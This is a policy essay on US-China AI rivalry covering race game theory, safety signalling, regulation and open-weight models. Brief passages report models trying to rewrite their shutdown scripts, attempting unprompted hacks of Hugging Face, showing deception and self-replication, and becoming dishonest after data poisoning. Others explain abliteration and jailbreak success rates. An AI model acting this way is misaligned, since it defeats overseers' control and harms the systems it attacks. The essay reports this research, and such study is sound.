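Chinese models are close behind American ones, but nobody knows exactly how close. In June 2026 Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while Washington kept tightening its chip controls. VandeHei, writing after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, says the expert consensus is half a year and warns that every new model changes the estimates. A small gap is weak evidence that Chinese companies intend to overtake American ones, because following is cheaper than leading. A company may stay a few months behind just by studying published methods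 and a rival's products.

The remaining worry is that Beijing could change its mind quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a 2024 essay that China would be a "formidable adversary" if the Party ever mobilised for AGI. China would have enough electricity. VandeHei cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* listed full nationalisation among three scenarios for Chinese AI. Chips are the main obstacle, since Huawei's are still well behind Nvidia's and a government order cannot close that gap in a year.

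According to jacquesthibs, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article in November warning that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid increase in its abilities. The article makes it harder to argue that nobody in authority in Beijing takes such ideas seriously. But leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion might want either to prevent one or to cause it first, and the article did not call for slowing down.

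On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not racing to AGI in 2025 and probably is not now, though several Chinese companies are trying to build it with much less money than their American rivals. This evidence is a weaker guide to 2027.

### One game or another

A small game with invented numbers shows why each government's beliefs about the other matter. Two governments each choose either to race or to restrain their AI development, for instance by holding back a dangerous model until they have tested it. The table gives the choosing government's payoff, where higher is better. The other government faces the same numbers.

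| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is 50 per cent, a government expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both sides held back. If *p* is 80 per cent, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains.

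Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will not.

People who disagree about what China wants are therefore disagreeing about which game the two governments are playing. If Beijing mainly wants wide use of AI, it gains little from being first, and its payoffs resemble those of the assurance game. Washington could then gain a lot by convincing Beijing that the United States will hold back too. If the first country to reach AGI wins everything, reassurance is useless, and only inspections and penalties that change the payoffs would help.

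The two governments may also value the outcomes differently. Suppose that being first alone is worth 5 to Washington but only 3 to Beijing. Washington then races whatever Beijing does. Beijing can see this, and since racing against a racing rival is worth 2 and holding back against one is worth 0, Beijing races too. One government's belief in a decisive prize is enough to produce a race that the other never wanted. This is how the race narrative could be self-fulfilling, as Transformer and others fear.

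A narrative can change the outcome by changing either the probability or the payoffs. Officials who describe a race as already under way lower *p*, a government's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Bessent's remark that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won makes falling behind look worse. If the payoff for restraint against a racing rival is −2 instead of 0, a government needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

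Governments' actions may reveal their payoffs better than their statements. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. A government whose payoff for being first was really 5 would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up, so American behaviour has fit the assurance game better than American speeches have.

The game leaves out the fact that governments can choose many degrees of caution and can adjust as they watch each other. It also treats each country as one player, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, with China as the excuse.

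### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would pose three dangers to the countries in it. The most obvious is losing, since at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

Racing could also lead to war, because it would speed up the use of AI in military decisions and leave leaders less time in a crisis. AI power is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. If one country's AI suddenly began to improve itself, the other might attack rather than wait for its own nuclear deterrent to become useless. Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack another nuclear power's data centres. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures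 could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology itself. Racing developers would have less time to make sure their systems pursue the goals people intend, and more reason to hide problems. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion, that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

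Loss of control affects the game differently from the other two dangers, because it would harm the government that held back as well as the one that raced. The table below shows how much confidence in its rival a government needs under different numbers, some of which include this shared harm.

| Change to the original numbers | Restraint is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Restraining against a racing rival pays −2 instead of 0 | 4/5 |
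| Racing against a restrained rival pays 5 instead of 3 | never better |
| Both sides lose 1 whenever either races | 1/2 |
| Racing against a restrained rival pays 5, and both sides lose 2 whenever either races | 2/3 |

In the last row, a large enough shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the assurance game, but only if both governments believe in the danger. Leaders who think that losing control of AI is science fiction will value the outcomes as they did before.

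### Whether the words reach the other side

Concern about race talk predates ChatGPT. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race and looked for other ways to describe AI development. In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Chinese scholar Xiao argues that once officials believe one side's gain is the other's loss, they interpret even the other's precautions as strategic moves, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage.

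The most specific report of such an effect comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

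The story is plausible but weak as evidence. It is one remark by an unnamed person, retold to a journalist months later, and a Chinese participant has some reason to blame American words when speaking to an American. The remark was about how hard an argument was to make, and no one has shown that a Chinese rule changed as a result. Premier Li Qiang announced China's own plan days after the American one, with a point on managing *anquan* risks, but his officials had presumably finished it before they saw the American plan.

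There is better evidence that what Americans say about AI reaches China. According to *Where does China stand in the AI* (Bit Wise, 2024), Chinese media quickly translate and analyse interviews with prominent Western figures in AI, whereas English speakers seldom read the Chinese equivalents. Chinese scholars also draw conclusions from American policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance thinks the policies of three successive administrations share the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI.

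But the center's article supports this reading with American actions, such as blacklisting Huawei. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, likewise blames American containment for fuelling China's technology plans. Harsh rhetoric and harsh measures have usually come together, and Chinese officials could conclude from the chip restrictions alone that Washington is hostile. The rhetoric may have some effect of its own, but nobody has separated it from the effect of the export controls.

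The clearest case of one country's language influencing the other's ran from China to the United States. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with the State Council's 2017 plan. American defence and technology circles noticed the plan at once, and a consultancy and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Beijing therefore helped to start the race narrative that its diplomats now complain about.

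Race talk has also made cooperation politically harder inside the United States, though it has not always prevented it. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports. Trump and Xi nonetheless agreed on an AI dialogue a few months later, while Bessent was still warning about the end of tomorrow.

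### The cold war analogy

Some Americans go beyond calling it a race and describe an "AI cold war". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in another clip from the Brookings podcast. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature that uses the cold war comparison and finds that the comparison rests largely on securitisation, since officials and commentators treat AI's military uses as central to national security and ideological competition.

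Critics cited by He and Heeks say that the comparison exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and makes joint research and regulation harder. They also say that it encourages a military build-up, which then makes the comparison seem accurate. Dividing the world in two also leaves out every other country that develops or uses AI, and He and Heeks want researchers to study those countries in their own right.

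The charge of exaggeration is weaker now because Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2025. The objection about other countries is stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, but American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese developers still want American chips. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

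He and Heeks review arguments and do not measure the narrative's effects, so their study cannot show that the Cold War comparison has caused any militarisation. The comparison can be used to argue for cooperation as well as for building faster. Xiao, who wants to drop the language of a race, cites Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as a model for the United States and China.

### What would settle the question

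In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs largely ended the dispute over this "missile gap" in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had only a few. Photographs can't show what a government wants from AI, but some signs of its aims would be visible.

The clearest sign that Beijing was racing to build AGI would be an order to move chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent into a single programme. Construction, power contracts and complaints from the companies that lost their chips would probably reveal it. Another sign would be if the leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models and methods and their researchers stopped appearing at conferences. Beijing's advice to AI executives in 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States was a small step towards such secrecy. Officials might also set a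 date for AGI and make a ministry responsible for meeting it, as they did with targets for the AI+ Initiative. If Chinese companies gained access to many more good chips and none of this followed, the case that Beijing has other aims would be much stronger, because a shortage of chips could no longer explain its restraint.

It is harder to find out whether American talk changes Chinese policy. Trump's decision to rename AI "super intelligence" is an accidental test because it changed the words without changing the chip rules. If such talk has a large effect, superintelligence should start to appear as a goal in Chinese plans and budgets over the next year or two. But AI is improving so fast that Chinese officials might adopt the goal anyway, and the chip rules changed again in November. Internal drafts or interviews in which officials cited American statements as their reason would be far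 better evidence, but outsiders rarely get either.

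## Is talk of safety sincere or a tool of rivalry?

A government that would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same needs some way to judge the rival's intentions. Speeches about safety are the obvious evidence, but people in Washington and Beijing suspect that the other side's speeches are part of the competition.

### The two charges

The suspicion in Washington is that Beijing talks about safety to slow American companies down and gain a say in making the rules. A rule that slows every developer equally hurts the leader most, so a country that is behind can benefit from such a rule whether or not it fears accidents. The best evidence for this suspicion comes from the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, reports that the Americans sent technical experts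 while the Chinese sent diplomats more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. According to the essay, Chinese policy also still lags behind Chinese talk about AI risk.

Beijing says openly that it wants a larger part in making the rules, so that half of the charge is true but not much of an accusation. There is less evidence for the claim about slowing American companies. Beijing's main proposals since 2023 call for testing, human control and shared access, but not for a pause or a limit on the size of models. In September Xiao noted that Beijing had not published an agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. If Beijing wanted to use the dialogue to constrain American laboratories, it would probably have set more of the agenda itself.

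Beijing counters that Washington uses AI's dangers as an excuse to contain China. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mission statement of the American testing centre formerly called CAISI, supports this charge fairly well. The centre tests American companies' models, but it is also supposed to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models and "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add in The Wire China that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. According to Xiao, Washington has also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. When Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI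 companies this summer, China's Ministry of Commerce complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

The charge that safety talk is a tool of rivalry does not quite fit American officials, who usually defend chip controls on national security grounds and have mostly avoided the word "safety" since Vance's speech in Paris. A fairer criticism is that they see danger mainly in what China might do. Chinese agencies can likewise focus on danger from the United States. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

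### What makes a signal worth believing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is harder for a bluffer to send. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, because able students find it easier to finish. James Fearon later distinguished two ways for a government to send such a signal. It can sink costs, by spending money now on something a bluffer would not buy, or tie its hands, by making a promise that would be painful to break.

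Giving up profit can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an observer thinks a rival government is equally likely to be sincere or cynical about safety. If 95 per cent of sincere governments and 90 per cent of cynical ones would give a speech about safety, hearing one raises the observer's estimate of sincerity from 50 to only 51 per cent. If 30 per cent of sincere governments and 3 per cent of cynical ones would hold back a profitable model, seeing the government do so raises the estimate from 50 to 91 per cent. If the government doesn't hold the model back, the estimate falls only to 42 per cent, because most sincere governments wouldn't have done so either.

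The useful evidence of sincerity is the action each government has required of its own companies, or paid for itself, on dangers that would matter even without a rival. American chip controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but they don't show sincerity about safety, because a government that cared only about winning would accept that loss. China's "core socialist values" test also burdens its own companies, but for the sake of political control.

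### What Beijing asks of Chinese companies

The clearest case of the Chinese state delaying a model is still from 2023, when Baidu waited about six months for an assessment that puts political content first. Regulators have since widened their demands. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes tougher enforcement this year, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration penalised apps that broke the labelling rules, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's most valuable companies. Labels help the public recognise deepfakes and help officials trace who made them, so this evidence is consistent with either motive.

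Chinese officials have also begun to write about more extreme dangers. In a September 2025 safety framework, they warned that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and might copy itself beyond human control, and that open models make misuse easier to spread. A third version, in September 2026, extended the framework to AI agents and open-source models. In July authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions everyday problems such as data leaks and false answers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned standards partly meant to stop AI escaping human control, but gives no date.

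In a recent opinion, China's Supreme People's Court decided that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

None of these rules slows American laboratories. China also kept issuing them after July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought Chinese models closer to the American ones. If Beijing valued safety only as a way to slow the leader, its interest should have faded as the gap narrowed. This counts somewhat against the American charge, although much of the new material is guidance or plans, which are easy to issue.

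Publication of test results is the weakest part of the Chinese safety record. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The total must include many minor versions, and companies may have tested privately or shown their results to regulators. But Beijing has not required them to publish their results, though it could.

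Some Chinese companies have restricted the release of their own models on safety grounds. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax found its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes, find serious flaws in widely used software and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek has set stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. The companies made these decisions themselves, but Ma's article praised them in Global Times, a Party newspaper, which suggests that officials at least do not object.

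### What Washington asks of American companies

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of models above a threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI had also signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

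The much more drastic suspension that gave Beijing its example of the risks of depending on foreign AI came ten days after the order. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

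By the usual test, this was a costly signal. The government interrupted sales by a leading American company and, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), cut off the National Security Agency's (NSA) access to Mythos. A government concerned only with winning the race would hardly have done this. A grudge against Anthropic, which some of Trump's allies blame for the alarm about AI, would not easily explain the limits on OpenAI.

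Still, the signal reflects concern for security more than for safety. The order to Anthropic sorted users by nationality, though an American criminal with the same model could do just as much damage. When the government lifted the controls after about two weeks, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers normally use "alignment" to mean that an AI system does what people intend. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that in September the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from British government testers until it was sure that American systems were secure. Using fewer competent testers would reduce safety while increasing American control.

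Outsiders also cannot check how officials judge the danger. The NSA's director helps set the secret threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. The government never published its order to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). By November, officials at CAISSI were being asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the June restrictions involved no law, no process and no oversight.

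The United States has one binding disclosure law for frontier developers, California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Because it is a state law, it is evidence about whether California's legislators are sincere about safety, not whether the White House is.

### Eighteen models in Shanghai

Funding safety research costs less than delaying a product, but it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. The main Chinese example is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). The lab, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 models in July 2025, nine of them American, one French, and eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It tested for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between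 AI agents.

The researchers assessed these dangers using "red lines", outcomes that nobody should tolerate, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, also crossed it for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and wanted more study before making a firmer claim. The Foreign Affairs essay presents this as a finding of such risks in most models, which is stronger than the lab's own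 wording.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a further round that February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They covered 13 newer models, eight of them from six Chinese companies but none from DeepSeek. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons, and collusion. They found that making 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data faulty was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that reminding AI agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. The models still failed at cyberattacks that needed long planning, though M4 has probably made this result obsolete.

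Shanghai AI Lab's work is better evidence of concern about safety than anything Beijing's diplomats have said. The lab published unflattering results about Chinese products and tested for the same dangers that worry American laboratories. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents similar work from institutes in Beijing and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But Shanghai AI Lab cannot make Alibaba suspend anything, and no regulator has adopted its red lines as law. American public research is also limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the government's capacity as insufficient for extreme risks and recommends a much larger CAISI with secure computing facilities.

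### Forty-four documents

Another way to look for sincerity is to compare what each side writes for readers at home rather than for those it wants to impress abroad. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include laws, draft laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models, but not international declarations. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and marked 430 passages by the risk or method of governance involved. Two of them then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled differences by discussion.

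| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
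| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The strong agreement on risks concerns ordinary product quality, where nobody has much reason to lie. Agreement on the most dangerous capabilities was only moderate because the two sides tested for different things. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classified this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would help a weapon-maker beyond what the internet already offers. So a model that gives good laboratory advice in harmless words might pass a Chinese safety evaluation and fail an American one.

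The two countries also use other shared terms differently. American documents treat outside audits as desirable in themselves, whereas Chinese ones present them as an option for companies that can't do the work alone. Both countries had a kind of registration for AI, but the American version depended on computing power and the Chinese one on whether a service could sway public opinion. Chinese standard-setters also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

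The comparison reflects an earlier period. Much of its American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before the paper appeared. Since then, the Chinese framework of September 2025 has moved closer to the American concern with weapons, while American officials have focused less on bias. The researchers also did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so the line between "moderate" and "weak" is partly a matter of judgement.

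Safety terms can also lose their meaning within one country. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that American AI developers have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" from engineering, stripped them of their meaning, and used a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards for military AI. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a public upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a comparable figure for AI. Without one, a government can order many tests without ever having to act on the results.

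### Using words and meaning them

Motives can be mixed. Officials in Beijing may fear losing control of AI and also see that raising the subject gains China support at the UN. Bessent may worry about accidents and also want American companies to write the tests. Neither would be lying, and it is more practical for the other side to ask whether the government will keep its word when doing so hurts its interests.

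People who appeal to a principle for advantage can also find themselves bound by it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", because it is awkward to abandon a principle after arguing from it in public. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act mainly to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents then used its human rights clauses against the Soviet government for years. The government imprisoned many of them, so the effect was slow.

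The Foreign Affairs essay cites the case of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese authorities first hailed the achievement, then punished him when scientists around the world objected. They later restricted such research by law and set up a national ethics committee. Foreign criticism seems to have worked because Beijing wanted Chinese science to look responsible. But Beijing had little to lose by giving up gene-edited babies and would lose far more by giving up a leading AI model.

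Some AI promises are specific enough for people to use in pressing their own governments. Xi asked countries to ensure that AI remains "always under human control". A Chinese scientist who wants stricter tests can now quote him, which is safer than quoting an American. Trump's officials have offered to exchange methods for testing models before release, so a member of Congress can ask why American testing is secret and voluntary. Terms such as "trustworthy" or "people-centred" are much less useful, because almost any policy satisfies them.

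### What would tell the readings apart

M4 is a good test of whether Beijing's talk of safety is sincere. If regulators stopped or limited a Chinese model because it can attack computer systems, and not because of its politics, it would be hard to maintain that Chinese safety talk is only for show. The evidence of sincerity would be stronger if the limits hurt a Chinese company in a foreign market. It would be weaker if Chinese negotiators made progress on accidents depend on access to chips, or lost interest in testing once a Chinese model took the lead.

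Washington could best show that its safety concerns are sincere by applying the June restrictions according to what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Publishing the threshold, or at least letting independent experts examine it, would show that officials are prepared to be held to it. If the administration restricts American models only when foreigners might use them, and tests Chinese models mainly to warn customers away, Beijing's view that safety talk is a tool of rivalry will look right.

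Both governments will also find flaws in each other's models. Cybersecurity researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. An agency that did the same for a rival would give up a chance to embarrass the rival and gain little except fewer accidents. The two governments could use the incident channel for these reports, though the public might never learn of them.

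## Is openness a public good, a danger or a bid for influence?

Looking for flaws in a rival's AI is much easier when anyone can download it. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. The American testing centre CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, ran them on its own servers and finished its assessment on 8 July. Like CAISI, criminals could download and run the model without asking permission.

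### What a company gives up

An open-weight release is a set of files containing the model's trained parameters. GLM-5.3 Flash, a later Zhipu model, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running such a model costs far more than storing it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. Users can rent the hardware instead of buying it.

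A company that keeps its weights private and sells access online can filter requests, close a suspicious account or withdraw the model. It gives up all three powers if it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can leave out the filters or alter the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested safeguards with prompts alone, and therefore describes those results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

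In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### The case for release

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Open weights come close to this, since a copy costs almost nothing. A university can study an open model, a company can use it on private data without sending the data abroad, and a government can adapt it to its own language. None of them can lose access overnight the way Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

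Open release also allows outside scrutiny. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat a test on open weights, whereas users of a closed model have to trust tests that the developer or a few partners ran. DeepSeek makes this argument in a policy it published on 3 December, and also claims there that open release speeds up research and innovation.

Openness also helps defenders. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender with only closed models would have depended on the consent of their developers, including OpenAI.

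### The case against

Anyone can use an open model, including people who want to break into hospital computer systems. The strongest recent example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks with little human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own Claude models.

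Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a single success is reasonable because attackers can usually try again.

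Supporters of release reply that a model should be judged by the danger it adds. If criminals can already get an equally capable model, one more changes little. This is a good argument for releasing a model when an equally capable one is already available, but it doesn't support releasing the first one. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before using their most dangerous models, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

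Defenders also have less time to prepare than they used to. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had narrowed this year. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older.

### Users and dependence

A country whose companies give away good models may gain customers and influence as well as goodwill. Webster expects people who build on Chinese models to think better of China and perhaps buy more from its cloud companies. Cheap Chinese models also undercut the prices that American companies need to charge. A developer who has built a product around one family of models will often use the next version, which gives the models' maker some influence over formats and technical standards.

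Chinese open models' share of use has grown quickly, though nobody can count it exactly. A study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face put Chinese developers at about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers at about 16 per cent, the first time China had led. In December 2025, a study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, found that Chinese open models had handled about 13 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic over the previous year. Their share had been about 1 per cent in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks.

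Both figures are a year old in a market that changes monthly, and both are biased. The download count includes repeated downloads of the same files by automated systems, and Alibaba's Qwen family comes in many small versions that add to its total. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude anyone who runs a model privately. Still, Chinese models have gained ground abroad since then, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story.

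*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, describes the world as "hooked" on China's open models and worried that Beijing might cut off the supply. Users would keep every model they had already downloaded, but models become outdated within months, so users depend on new releases.

### How Washington came round to open models

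Before 2025, American debate was mostly about whether open models would help criminals or China. Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department for advice on open models. In July 2024 its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. That month Zuckerberg argued that China would probably steal closed American models anyway, and that openness would help make American models the standard. In November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Even so, the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule set export controls on advanced model weights but exempted open ones.

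DeepSeek changed the debate on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. R1 was a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

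The Trump administration made open models part of its competition with China. Its Action Plan of July 2025 said that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values", which could become global standards in business and research. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models. It also told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

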